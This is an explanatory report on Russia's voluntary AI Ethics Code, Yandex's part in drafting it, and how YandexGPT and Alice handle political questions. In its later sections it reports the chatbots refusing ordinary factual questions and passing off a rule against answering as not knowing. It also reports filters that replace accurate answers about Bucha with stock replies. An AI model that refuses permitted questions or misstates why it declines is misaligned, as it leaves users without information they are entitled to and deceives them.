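# Yandex and Russia's AI Ethics Code, 2021 to 2025

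## How the Code was written and what Yandex contributed, 2019 to 2021

Russia's national AI Ethics Code (the Code) is a voluntary set of principles for building and using artificial intelligence in civilian life. Companies, universities and state bodies have been signing it since 26 October 2021. It is soft law, meaning it guides conduct but carries no legal penalty. Yandex, a member of the association that drafted the Code, signed it on the first day, about a year and a half before launching its large language model, YandexGPT, in May 2023.

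Yandex runs Russia's most popular search engine and, according to its *Principles*, is one of the largest internet companies in Europe. Its main domestic rival in AI is Sber, formerly Sberbank, a state-controlled bank founded in 1841 that now also sells groceries, taxi rides and other online services. Both belong to the AI Alliance, the industry association behind the Code. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, a brochure for prospective signatories, lists four other members at the time: VK (social networks), MTS (mobile phones), the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor.

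### The state plans behind the Code

President Vladimir Putin raised the idea of moral rules for AI two years before the companies signed any. On 10 October 2019, he issued Decree No. 490, which approved a national AI strategy through 2030 and ordered the government to prepare a federal project to carry it out (President of the Russian Federation, 2019). A month later, at Sber's annual AI Journey conference, he suggested that "the professional community and companies" think about a set of moral rules for dealings between people and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*.

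In 2020 the government added a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told the newspaper Kommersant (2021) that it was a sector-by-sector plan covering medicine, public administration, industry, transport, city planning, finance and space. The Code lists both the strategy and the concept among its legal foundations.

Putin returned to the subject at AI Journey on 4 December 2020. According to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American defence research organisation, he discussed the risks of AI and the importance of a moral and ethical code. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* adds that he wanted an "internal" code and stressed that the profession and business should take part in forming it.

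That same month the government set the federal project's budget at 36.3 billion rubles for 2021 to 2024, under a third of the 120 billion in Sberbank's first draft. CNA reported that one of the small items was a public discussion to identify the main ethical issues in using AI. Kommersant wrote that both the strategy and the federal project provided for a code. So writing the code was a state assignment, although companies were free not to join it. Chernyshenko treated it as one at the signing, when he said he was confident that the text fully met the President's request.

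### The AI rules Yandex already had

Kommersant reported that Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY were the only Russian companies with their own AI rules before the Code. The newspaper did not identify the Yandex document, which could be either of two.

The fuller one is a set of ten short guidelines from Yandex AI, the company's AI arm. Yandex aims for algorithms that people can trust "to make decisions on their own" and whose decisions are safe, predictable and reproducible. It promises to use varied training data, try to avoid bias, and base its algorithms on principles it can clearly explain. It says it takes full responsibility for what it builds, tests each product rigorously before launch and monitors it afterwards. The remaining guidelines cover safety standards, open-source releases, research and communication with the public.

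Yandex also publishes general company principles, three of which deal with AI. One is to choose training samples carefully. Another is to put security first, so all conclusions and predictions must be reproducible, and every trained model goes through laboratory tests before launch. The third is that ranking should always follow an algorithm whose principles the company can share openly.

Neither document has a date. Yandex says its general principles change over time, so the present wording is poor evidence of what they contained in 2021. One sentence, about rival search engines having appeared in Yandex's results for twenty years, cannot have been written before about 2017, because Yandex opened its search engine in 1997, but this does not date the rest of the text. Kommersant's remark is better evidence that some Yandex rules existed before October 2021, though it does not show what they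 contained.

The Code's full Russian text, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, has no clause on reproducibility. One would expect to find one if Yandex had brought these rules to the drafting, because reproducibility is fairly distinctive and appears in both texts of these rules. It also suits a search ranking better than a chatbot, which usually picks its words partly at random. The Code does not require testing before launch either. It recommends that AI Actors, its term for anyone who builds, supplies, buys, operates or regulates an AI system, assess risks at different stages of a system's life and monitor them over the long term. It also permits voluntary certification. The Code only loosely matches Yandex's promise to explain the principles of its algorithms, by recommending that users be given reliable information about what a system can do, its harms and its limits.

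Yandex's first guideline describes a future in which algorithms make their own decisions, whereas under the Code people should supervise every AI system and must not give it responsibility for moral choices. Sber's principles are closer to the Code. According to EWDN's *Sber adopts artificial intelligence ethics principles*, they begin with technology that is "governable and controllable as much as possible".

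There is also overlap on bias, responsibility and the sharing of tools and data, but it proves little about who wrote what. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues, 2021) reviewed AI principles from non-profit bodies around the world and found fairness, responsibility, transparency and privacy in more than half of them. Anyone drafting a code in 2021 would probably have included these.

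### Who drafted it

Accounts of who wrote the Code differ. TASS credited it jointly to the AI Alliance, the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center, an advisory body under the Russian government. AI Alliance Russia's announcement of the signing said its members drafted the Code with support from the Analytical Center, the ministry and the Presidential Administration. The headline in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) credited the Analytical Center with releasing it. The safest reading is that the association drafted the Code and the state was involved throughout. Abramova and colleagues at MGIMO, a university that signed the Code, described a year of preparation and a search for compromise between the state, academics and business, but did not record what anyone gave up.

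The draft went to at least three outside bodies, including Digital Economy, a non-profit organisation, and the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, which held a round table on 16 September 2021. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021) reports that Irina Rukavishnikova, a senior member of the Council's committee on constitutional legislation, said there that a code would not solve the whole problem and that its principles should develop into legal norms. Andrey Neznamov of Sber, who headed the Alliance's working group on regulation, spoke for the drafters.

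The third was the Civic Chamber, a consultative body for public organisations. Its hearing is the only documented occasion when someone from Yandex publicly argued for the draft. Alexander Krainov, then head of Yandex's Machine Intelligence Laboratory, said that AI now reaches millions of people, so the scale of any error grows dramatically, and that "we need restraining mechanisms". Neznamov then presented the principles. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Civic Chamber* gives no date for the hearing, which took place while the Code was still a draft.

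Accounts differ on how many experts took part. Chernyshenko told the signing forum that about 500 had worked on the Code. According to the Alliance's brochure, the drafters discussed it with more than 1,000 at the Civic Chamber, the Federation Council, Digital Economy and the Analytical Center. Both figures could be true, since some experts may have discussed the Code without helping to develop it. The brochure is also later than Chernyshenko's statement, since it mentions the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics of November 2021. Neither figure comes with a list of names, so they are little help in judging influence on the wording.

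### The "every person" clause

One line of the Code traces back to an argument from Yandex. Krainov, whom Kommersant identified as the company's director of AI development, made the argument at the time of the signing.

Engineers tune AI systems to make as few errors as possible. The remaining errors hardly matter when a system chooses music, but they do when it makes a decision that shapes someone's life. A hypothetical service that treats 99.9% of its 50 million users correctly still fails 50,000 people. If those people have something in common, such as a nationality, the average will hide discrimination. Krainov pointed out that this can happen without any prejudice on the developer's part. If a name or telephone number gets into the training data, the model can learn to infer a person's country from it without anyone noticing the correlation.

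Krainov said that a company with a monopoly has to be especially careful and cannot allow discrimination against even a very small group. Presumably this is because its users have nowhere else to go. He said the company should stop using a system that infringes such a group's rights, even when most users benefit. In Kommersant's paraphrase, this was why the Code gained its clause on protecting the rights of every individual. Krainov also wanted companies to weigh the harm of not using AI, since people make mistakes that it could prevent.

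The paraphrase includes a reason for the clause but not the name of whoever proposed it. At the Civic Chamber, Neznamov of Sber presented the protection of "every person" as the first principle. Yandex may have asked for the wording, or everyone may already have wanted it and Krainov may have been explaining it in terms that suited a dominant search company.

Much of the argument is missing from the signed text. The title of the first principle gives priority to the interests and rights of people "and of the individual person". But the Code has no provisions specific to dominant companies, and no clause requires or advises operators to shut down a system that benefits many people at the expense of a few. The rule on discrimination is also weaker than Krainov's argument calls for. AI Actors must ensure that their data and algorithms do not lead to *intentional* discrimination, but Krainov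 described accidental discrimination. For that, the Code only recommends creating methods and software to detect discrimination, which is close to what Krainov asked for at the forum.

A list in Kommersant suggests that an earlier version of the Code may have gone further. The newspaper printed eight main provisions beside its article, while the signed Code has six principles. The first provision covers the interests of people, "separate groups" and every person, and under the second, responsibility grows with the scale on which a company uses AI. Both phrases fit Krainov's argument well. Neither appears in the titles of the signed principles, although a clause on matching ethical attention to risk keeps some of the second. Another provision is that AI technologies "can and should" be used wherever they benefit people. Neznamov put it this way at the Civic Chamber, but the final text is slightly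 different. The list may preserve a draft, or it may be a loose popular version for newspaper readers.

Beyond this clause, Yandex's part in the wording is undocumented. The public record has no minutes of the working group, no marked-up drafts and no list of which member proposed what. Sber's role is better documented. Neznamov ran the regulatory group and presented the text at both hearings, and Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, said at the signing that the bank had "considerably contributed". HSE University in Moscow named its legal scholar Ruslan Ibragimov as a participant in the drafting, but nobody has named a drafter from Yandex.

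Krainov said more about why a company would want a code. He told Kommersant that users' trust is a business's most valuable capital and that a code is a way to raise it. He said a code would also help developers avoid repeating known mistakes and let companies tell society that "we are good".

### The signing on 26 October 2021

The ceremony took place at the TASS news agency in Moscow during the first international forum on AI ethics, subtitled "The Beginning of Trust". Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, attended. Signatories used Gosklyuch, a state mobile app for electronic signatures, which TASS called a first for such an agreement.

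All six members of the Alliance signed, as did the telecoms operator Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom, the property site Cian, the security firm InfoWatch, the Skolkovo innovation foundation and several universities and research institutes. Lists of the signatories differ slightly. HSE University included the Kurchatov Institute and the Sirius centre, but Chernyshenko left both out of the 25 organisations he named to Kommersant a month later, after a second round of signing at AI Journey. He hoped for about 100 signatories by the end of the year.

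Chernyshenko told the forum that society and the state had to minimise the risks of AI. Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the presidential office for information technology, expected the Code to help Russian developers sell abroad and wanted it to remain open to revision. Elena Bunina, chief executive of Yandex's Russian business, took part in the plenary session with Vedyakhin, Vyacheslav Nikolaev of MTS, Natalia Kaspersky of InfoWatch and the film director Fyodor Bondarchuk. HSE University reported that the heads of the companies, including Yandex, signed the Code, but it did not name Bunina there. The Alliance's announcement quoted executives from Sber, MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, but nobody from Yandex. The public register, AI Alliance Russia's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, lists Yandex second, after Sber.

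## What the Code says about AI risk

The Code is about a dozen pages long. The first part contains its principles and rules of conduct, and the second explains how organisations join and apply it. It covers only civilian systems, and only ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations have not yet settled, so every new AI law narrows its scope. But the term "AI Actor" includes even foreign firms that serve people in Russia.

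The rules of conduct fall under six principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect the interests and rights of people, collectively and individually.
2. Those who create and use AI must be conscious of their responsibility.
3. A human always answers for the consequences.
4. AI should serve its intended purpose and go where it will benefit people.
5. The interests of developing AI come before those of competition.
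6. Information about AI's progress, capabilities and risks should be as open and truthful as possible.

### "Must" and "encouraged"

The October 2021 English translation of the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* distinguishes between what AI Actors "must" do, what they "should" do and what they "are encouraged" to do. For instance, they must obey Russian law (clause 1.3), protect personal data (2.6) and use a system only for its stated purpose (4.1).

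The distinction between "must" and "should" comes mostly from the English translation. The Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, generally uses the same verb, *должны*, for both. It distinguishes instead between *должны* and *рекомендуется*, "it is recommended". The translation obscures this distinction in several places by rendering recommendations as "should", as in the provisions on monitoring risks over the long term (1.5), comparing rival systems fairly (5.1) and improving the resources available to developers (5.3).

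The Code is soft law, so its only binding demands are those that repeat existing law, which applies to companies whether or not they sign. The one incentive it offers is that signing and following the Code may count in an organisation's favour when it seeks support.

### The risk clauses

Clause 1.5 encourages, but does not require, AI Actors to assess the risks a system could pose to individuals, society, the state and human rights, starting when its training data is assembled. For "critical applications", in "special cases", it also encourages review by a neutral third party or an official body. The Code defines neither phrase. The review must not harm the system's performance or information security and must protect the developer's trade secrets, so a company that did not want outsiders inspecting its model could easily find a reason to refuse.

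Under clause 2.1, companies should pay attention to ethics in proportion to the risk. Assessors weigh both known and possible risks, considering how likely a threat is and how large it could be in the short and long term. But the clause has no risk levels, thresholds or list of dangerous uses, and only recommends that someone develop a method for assessing risk. Neznamov of Sber told Kommersant that the Code was more pragmatic than UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and geared to concrete cases, but the Code's text contains no such cases. He contrasted it with the stricter rules the European Union was then preparing, which would specify where companies could and could not use AI.

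Clause 2.4, on harm, has the strongest language. AI Actors must not allow anyone to use AI for the purpose of harming people's lives, health or property, or the environment. Any use of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm" is unacceptable, including its design and testing. Because the clause covers only purposeful harm, it excludes a driverless car that hits a pedestrian by mistake, just as the firm part of the rule on bias excludes accidental discrimination. Clause 2.3 covers some unintended harm by requiring precautions against "morally unacceptable" consequences that a company could reasonably foresee.

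Clause 2.5 encourages companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to let them end the conversation, but only where the exchange affects human rights or critical areas of a person's life. AI Alliance Russia's brochure mentions an AI system that taught at a university for six months without any student noticing. It is unclear whether a teaching assistant's work counts as a critical area.

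The clauses on human responsibility are firmer. People should supervise every system to a degree that depends on its purpose (3.1). Examples include recording important human decisions and keeping logs of the system's work. People should also be able to cancel or prevent the system's socially and legally significant decisions "where reasonably applicable". Under 3.2, AI Actors must not hand moral choices to a system, and a person, which can mean a company, must always answer for what the system does. The Code only recommends working out which company in a chain of suppliers is responsible.

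This was probably the least controversial part of the Code. In a poll published in Kommersant, 94% of Russians wanted AI in medicine to offer options and leave the decision to a human, and 92% wanted the same in education. Clause 3.2 has also lasted as a slogan. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko cited it at a youth festival in September 2026, according to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026). His version covered decisions people make on an AI's recommendation, whereas the clause covers all consequences of a system's work.

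### Risks present and missing

The Code is most specific about discrimination. Clause 1.4 lists race, nationality, gender, political views, religion, age, social and economic status, and information about private life. It also has a large exemption, under which treating groups of users differently does not count as discrimination if the company openly declares that its system does so.

Under clause 1.2, developers must forecast a system's effects on people's cognitive abilities and must not build one that purposefully harms those abilities. Clause 1.1 calls for preserving moral, spiritual and cultural values and the traditions of nations and ethnic groups. Clauses 2.6 and 2.7 cover data leaks and hacking, and clause 5.3 encourages developers to warn one another about critical vulnerabilities.

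*AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches* (Ignatyev, 2022) lists five groups of risks that ethical practice could reduce. Ignatyev is a researcher at MGIMO, one of the universities that signed the Code. The Code covers two of the groups at some length, violations of rights and the weakening of human thought. It covers the other three much less: poor or incorrect output, manipulation of people (including during elections), and disruption of the economy and labour market. It mentions neither elections nor unemployment, and comes closest in 2.1, which calls for forecasting the "socio-economic consequences" of major decisions.

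The Code also has no clause against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Kommersant noted that UNESCO's recommendation opposes both uses. In the same issue, Neznamov said that the Code already reflected all of UNESCO's main principles, so Russia would need no further documents.

Timing explains some of this. The brochure's examples of harm include a recruiting tool that favoured men, a hospital system that put richer patients first and a police system that led to wrong decisions about particular social groups. All of them happened abroad and involved software that sorts people. A drafter with those cases in mind would worry about bias and have little reason to ask whether machine-written text was true.

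The Code recommends tools to detect the hidden discrimination that worried Krainov of Yandex. He also argued that companies should count the harm of *not* using AI. The Code has no equivalent provision, because clause 2.1 covers only the risks that AI creates. The closest is the fourth principle, on introducing AI where it benefits people.

### A political question to a chatbot

Suppose someone in Moscow asks a chatbot what happened at a protest, and repeating one version of events would break a Russian law. Under Clause 1.3, the company must obey the law in everything it does with AI, which largely determines how the chatbot can answer. The Code's scope has the same effect, because the Code does not apply where the law already regulates something.

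Clause 6.1 encourages companies to give users credible information about the AI system, which does not include information about the protest. On a generous reading, it encourages the company to tell users that its chatbot avoids certain subjects, as one of the system's "existing limitations".

Clause 1.2 provides a better argument against a misleading answer. It requires measures to preserve people's autonomy and right to choose, and steering them towards a false belief is hard to reconcile with that. Someone defending the chatbot's silence could cite the traditions and values in clause 1.1. The rule on discrimination would be relevant only if the chatbot guessed users' politics and answered them differently as a result. Clause 3.2 would prevent the company from blaming the model for anything the chatbot wrote.

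A company could follow every clause of the Code by having its system refuse to answer and explain why. Refusing without an explanation would depart only from a recommendation. It is harder to judge whether an answer that left out the main facts without saying so would comply, because no clause requires a system's answers to be complete or true. Yandex had to choose among these responses for YandexGPT from May 2023.

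### The version for foreigners

The same question could lead to a different result outside Russia. AI Alliance Russia filed a second English version of the Code in May 2023, with most references to Russia removed.

| Clause | October 2021 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, obeying the law | "legislation of the Russian Federation" | "national legislation" |
| 2.1, forecasting the effects of major decisions | "taking into account national priorities" | no such phrase |
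| 2.4, systems capable of deliberate harm | "unacceptable" | "prohibited" |
| 2.9, universal AI | "strong"; its use under state control | "general"; its use still under state control |
| 4.2, encouraging development | "taking into account national priorities" | no such phrase |
| 5.3, cooperation | a "national school" of AI development; Russian investors | an "international school"; investors from anywhere |

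The legal basis also changed. The 2021 text lists the Russian Constitution and the National Security Strategy, while the later one refers to the national legislation of each AI Actor and to international treaties. The change was probably meant to help recruit foreign companies, which could hardly promise to serve Russia's national priorities. The Russian text includes those priorities in both places.

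The new version also corrects the mistranslated recommendations in 1.5, 5.1 and 5.3. However, its word "prohibited" is stronger than the Russian *недопустимо* ("inadmissible"). It is also an odd choice because nobody can enforce the document.

### Clause 2.9 and strong AI

Clause 2.9 is titled "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems), but its text never mentions recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the better version then makes the next improvement. The text encourages AI Actors to cooperate in checking information about possible ways to create strong AI, the Code's term for a universal system, and in preventing possible threats. It also places the use of strong AI under state control.

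The clause does not specify the threats or the state body in charge, or define when a system counts as strong. It puts only the use of such a system under state control, so a company could build one without violating the wording of the Code.

Kommersant reported that participants at the forum disagreed most about when strong AI would arrive. Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, expected it in seven to ten years depending on the industry, or between 2028 and 2031. Kirill Kaem of the Skolkovo foundation said at least 15 years, and Igor Pivovarov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology said several decades. These forecasts are a poor guide to when clause 2.9 would start to matter, because the speakers mostly had in mind a machine with an inner self that makes its own choices, which differs from a universal system and is much harder to test for.

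Alexander Osadchuk, acting head of the Defence Ministry's research directorate, was more worried. He said that technologies were "beginning to teach themselves" and that Russia must not miss the moment when strong AI appeared. He called for "guaranteed control" over its development, which goes further than clause 2.9. The Code does not cover the ministry's own military systems.

Sergey Izrailit, also of Skolkovo, doubted that a code for developers would help once a truly intelligent machine existed. He said nobody could explain good and bad to it, because interpreting the Code takes a lot of common sense. He wanted more concrete provisions, and Kommersant suggested machine-readable law as a possible solution.

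By 2026, concern had shifted to existing systems. Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме призвали не допустить потери контроля человека над ИИ* (2026) reported that Anton Nemkin, a member of parliament's lower house, expected control over autonomous AI agents to become a key security issue, especially if they could act on the internet by themselves. He opposed stopping or artificially slowing AI development.

### The case for voluntary rules, and the doubts

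Krainov's business case for signing was essentially about reputation. Andzhey Arshavsky, head of data analysis at Gazprom Neft, was blunter. He called signing a declaration and, "in a good sense", an advertising campaign. He added that compulsion would kill everything good in it. Gazprom Neft belonged to the association that drafted the Code, so he was unlikely to be hostile to it.

The two men agreed on what a signatory gains, but Krainov also thought trust would be fragile. He said that when an AI system failed, people would remember only that incident, not how much accidents or wrong diagnoses had decreased. Vyacheslav Nikolaev of MTS had a different motive. He said business should restrain itself without waiting for binding rules.

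Ruslan Ibragimov, an MTS vice-president who had helped draft the Code, thought its rules could gain legal force. If enough companies followed them, they would become business custom, which Russian law recognises as a source of law. Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021), in *Этика и регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, had already argued for using ethics alongside law and technical standards. Chernyshenko ruled out compulsion for the time being, "at least until we see direct risks" of ethical breaches.

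Others doubted that signatures would change much. Serebryanikova told TASS that companies and government needed new internal processes, because codes would hardly improve anyone's life unless people applied them. Alexander Tormasov, rector of Innopolis University, wanted every claim that a technology was ethical to be supported by a set of tests, written by one group of people and run by another. Yakov Somov of the education company Lektorium said start-ups should ignore ethics, seek profit and leave the moral questions to corporations and the state.

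The harshest assessment, *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2022), came a year later and drew on interviews with 50 policymakers, company representatives and academics in Russia. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) describes unenforceable self-regulation as a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry. Officials gave it deliberately, believing that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. The danger was "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethical language to look responsible without changing what it does. The Code does little to prevent this, since it does not require signatories to publish risk assessments or report failures.

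## What YandexGPT would and would not say, 2023 to 2026

Yandex launched YandexGPT on 17 May 2023 inside Alice, its voice assistant. The first users were people who already had a device or app with Alice, according to Respublica's *Censored AI*, a sharply critical 2026 article from a Lithuanian civil resistance group. www1.ru (2023) reported that in June Yandex invited companies to apply for a closed trial on Yandex Cloud, its platform for renting computing power and software. Applicants had to describe the task they wanted the model to do. Those admitted could try it in a browser or connect it to their own products.

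### Rules for customers

The contractual rules are mostly about legality. Yandex's acceptable use policy for its cloud forbids customers from storing or distributing illegal content, falsifying data or using the services in ways that break any law. In effect, the policy passes on to customers the duty that clause 1.3 of the Code places on Yandex.

Business customers can restrict the models further. Yandex's *Security* describes guardrails for AI Studio, the part of its cloud that offers the language models. A moderation model checks requests and answers against the customer's policies, and dictionaries of terms provide a second check. Yandex also has its own ethical guidelines for YandexART, its image model, and requests that break them can fail, according to Yandex Cloud's *Error codes* (2025). An overlong prompt produces the same error code, so developers have to read the accompanying message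 to find out what went wrong.

By default, the models log everything a developer sends them, according to Yandex Cloud's *Disabling request logging* (2025). Anyone sending personal or confidential data has to add an option to the request that turns logging off, and Yandex then does not save the request on its servers.

Investigators can request users' stored questions. Yandex says it considers only formal requests from state agencies and discloses no more than necessary, but this offers users limited reassurance where the law forbids certain statements. According to *Punished for a Prompt*, an analysis by T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian scientists, people already avoid subjects that seem risky because AI services store their chats and law enforcement has access to the servers of companies such as Yandex and Sber.

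### Where the limits come from

A company can limit a chatbot's answers at several points. A language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If the developers remove every mention of a subject from that collection, the model will have no information about it. T-invariant considers this the most effective method, but the model then tends to make up plausible answers about the missing subject.

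Most developers therefore train on fuller data and shape the model's behaviour afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on sample questions paired with the kind of answers they want, which can include polite refusals. Human raters also mark the model's own answers as good or bad, and further training makes answers like the good ones more likely. A model trained in these ways to decline questions about a war will usually do so, but it will occasionally answer one.

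Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Lite, a small model that anyone can use, in two versions. One went through a later training stage called alignment, which taught it to carry out instructions, d-economy.ru reported. According to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025), this version also has "basic ethical settings" that users can adapt to their own requirements.

An output filter is separate from the model. It checks each finished answer and replaces it with a stock reply if it touches a listed subject. Filters are crude, but developers can update them quickly, which matters in Russia because the authorities keep naming new "foreign agents" and declaring more universities "undesirable". A company can add each new name to a filter soon after the state announces it, for far less than it would cost to retrain the model each time.

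T-invariant gives the example of *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel of 2021 and 2022 caught up in the state's campaign against "LGBT influence" in books. If asked about the novel, Alice will most likely reply that it does not know enough to answer. The model holds detailed information about the book, and removing it would be prohibitively expensive. The reply presents a rule against answering as a lack of knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with clause 6.1 of the Code, on telling users about a system's limits.

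Respublica describes the same mechanism on screen. A user asked whether Ukraine had staged the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops massacred civilians in early 2022. Alice began with an accurate answer that pointed to the Russian military, but then a line about topics on which it was better to stay silent replaced the text.

### The dispute of May 2024

The first prominent attack came from Dmitry Medvedev, the former president and deputy chairman of the Security Council. According to The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*, he asked when the United States passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets and where a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera was located. The chatbot replied that it was still learning and did not want to look stupid. He also asked for the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city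 that Ukraine often shells. The chatbot answered 429 km, but replied evasively when he repeated the question.

Answering these questions doesn't require an opinion. When Alice withholds the distance between two cities, the cause looks more like a filter triggered by place names than a considered policy on what Alice should discuss.

Medvedev called the chatbot a "terrible coward" and said its evasions gave grounds to regard Yandex's management as foreign agents. That status brings many restrictions, including a ban on publishing advertising, so this was a serious threat to a company that sells advertising. It was worse because, as The Bell noted, co-founder Arkady Volozh and his team had handed Yandex over to a group of Russian investors only days earlier.

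Later that month Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, took up the complaint at a St Petersburg forum on rights in the digital age. He objected that neither Alice nor Marusia, VK's assistant, would say whom Donbas belonged to or what had happened in Bucha. He said he had expected harsh propaganda from ChatGPT, but it gave him both sides' opinions. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants*, he denied that the issue was censorship and called it a question of the nation's attitude to its history.

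Krainov, who had argued for the Code in 2021, responded for Yandex. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, he said the company could tolerate mistakes on some topics, but on others a mistake might bring criminal charges. "Avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now," he said, because a bad answer would most likely lead to a complete ban.

Igor Ashmanov, a member of Fadeyev's council, then brought up children, to whom companies market these assistants as companions. *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that he saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha and another calls it an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said.

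Fadeyev and Ashmanov both disliked the silence, but Ashmanov did not want children to hear the kind of two-sided answer that had pleasantly surprised Fadeyev. Krainov's position makes more sense given that Yandex could not have satisfied both men.

Krainov does not name a law in the published quotes. Respublica points to the articles of the Criminal Code on "fakes" about the army, and T-invariant to the offence of "discrediting" the Armed Forces. Under such laws a truthful answer can be dangerous, since an accurate account of Bucha contradicts the state's version. The rules on foreign agents, undesirable organisations and the "LGBT extremist organization" put more content off limits, and the range of forbidden content keeps growing. A draft AI law would define when a developer is responsible for a model's illegal output.

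### "Devoid of political stance"

Under Yandex's published principles, its services are to be "totally devoid of political stance or connotation" and equally suitable for everyone. The company says it does not change products on the state's orders and tries to base its services on the most complete and accurate understanding of reality it can get. But it also promises to respect each market's laws and culture.

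Refusing to discuss Donbas arguably keeps the first promise, because silence endorses neither side. But if a chatbot avoids mainly the subjects one government is sensitive about, its users have to rely on the most prominent version elsewhere, which in Russia is the state's. Yandex may also have kept its promise about state orders, though only narrowly. Krainov described no order, only a company guessing what would get it banned, but the effect on the product is much the same.

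The promise of completeness fares worst. A missing distance from Kyiv to Belgorod is hard to defend as either neutral or accurate.

### How often the model refused

Medvedev and Fadeyev offered a handful of examples, while Noels, Bied and colleagues at Ghent University counted refusals systematically in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They gave 14 models, including YandexGPT 4 Lite and Sber's GigaChat, the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. A separate language model compared each of the 156,486 responses with the person's Wikipedia page and marked 3.3% as refusals and 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning invented content.

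The researchers call a refusal or canned reply *hard censorship* and an answer that omits or plays down important facts *soft censorship*. They use both terms without assuming that anyone intended the result.

| Share of requests refused | Requests in Russian | Figures born in Russia | Figures born in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | 33.5% | 38.1% | 16.0% |
| YandexGPT | 27.0% | 30.5% | 13.4% |
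| Gemini, default safety filters | 3.4% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The two Russian models refused far more often than the rest, and both refused most often about people born in Russia. YandexGPT refused about half as often in English as in Russian, but its refusal rate in Spanish was 26.1%. Respublica, citing the study, wrote that the model refused far less often in foreign languages, which is wrong for Spanish. The Spanish rate also weakens the idea that Yandex tuned the refusals purely for a domestic audience.

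Noels and colleagues classed refusals as canned when identical text came back for many different people. They judged that a filter probably produced these, and attributed the rest to the model itself. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals in Russian were canned. Canned replies accounted for only 4.0 percentage points of YandexGPT's 27.0% refusal rate in Russian, but 21.2 points of its 26.1% rate in Spanish.

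Taken at face value, this would mean that Yandex trained its model to be reticent in Russian and used a filter mainly for Spanish, which would be odd given how fast Russian bans change. Alternatively, the filter may have had more set phrases in Russian, so each appeared too rarely to count as canned. The researchers acknowledge that their cut-off between the two types may be unreliable.

YandexGPT refused with a canned reply for 23.4% of figures born in Russia, 10.5% of those born in the United States and 2.7% of those born in Latin America. Refusals worded by the model were less common for Russians (7.2%) than for Latin Americans (14.0%). Some of these were only statements that the model had no information about the person, as one would expect for politicians who are obscure in Russia. The canned replies, which were most common for Russians, are therefore the better sign of deliberate moderation.

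To measure soft censorship, the team looked for facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned. In English, these facts included accusations of serious crimes against 47 Russian-born figures. YandexGPT left out such an accusation in 2.1% of cases, the lowest rate of all 14 models, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4o. But refusing to discuss a person does not count as an omission, so this rate may not reflect how it treated the most sensitive Russians. Across all regions, Noels and colleagues placed YandexGPT among the models with more omissions, but noted that its answers were also shorter. At least in English, YandexGPT tended to refuse to discuss Russians rather than leave out the accusations against them.

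### Why the same model ranked as the safest

*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite verdict on YandexGPT. It tested 12 models for safety in Kazakh and Russian, and YandexGPT ranked safest in Russian. The 4,383 Russian questions covered 17 types of harm, from leaks of private data and help with crime to politically sensitive topics. Some questions were openly provocative, some disguised the same request, and others were harmless but contained alarming words. GPT-4o judged the answers, and on a sample of 1,000 Russian ones it agreed with human judges about 91% of the time on whether an answer was safe.

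YandexGPT scored 93.6% and Anthropic's Claude 93.5%. YandexGPT gave 282 unsafe answers and Claude 283, but mostly on different topics. On topics specific to Kazakhstan and Russia, YandexGPT gave 82 unsafe answers, Claude 265 and GPT-4o 464. On all other topics, YandexGPT gave 200, Claude 18 and GPT-4o 80. YandexGPT's 200 was the most among the six models for which the researchers published a breakdown, and 125 of those answers were in the category of malicious uses, which includes crime and disinformation.

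The scoring explains much of this. A refusal automatically counted as safe, but for regional topics the judge also had to consider whether an answer contradicted the official position or offered alternative viewpoints. A truthful account of a suppressed protest could therefore score worse than "I don't know". Goloburda and colleagues noticed that YandexGPT often gave such replies, sometimes in Russian when the question was in Kazakh, and suspected that a filter produced them.

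A little arithmetic shows how refusals can raise a safety score and a censorship score together. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of all questions, and a share *u* of the answers it does give are unsafe. Then:

- hard censorship = *r*
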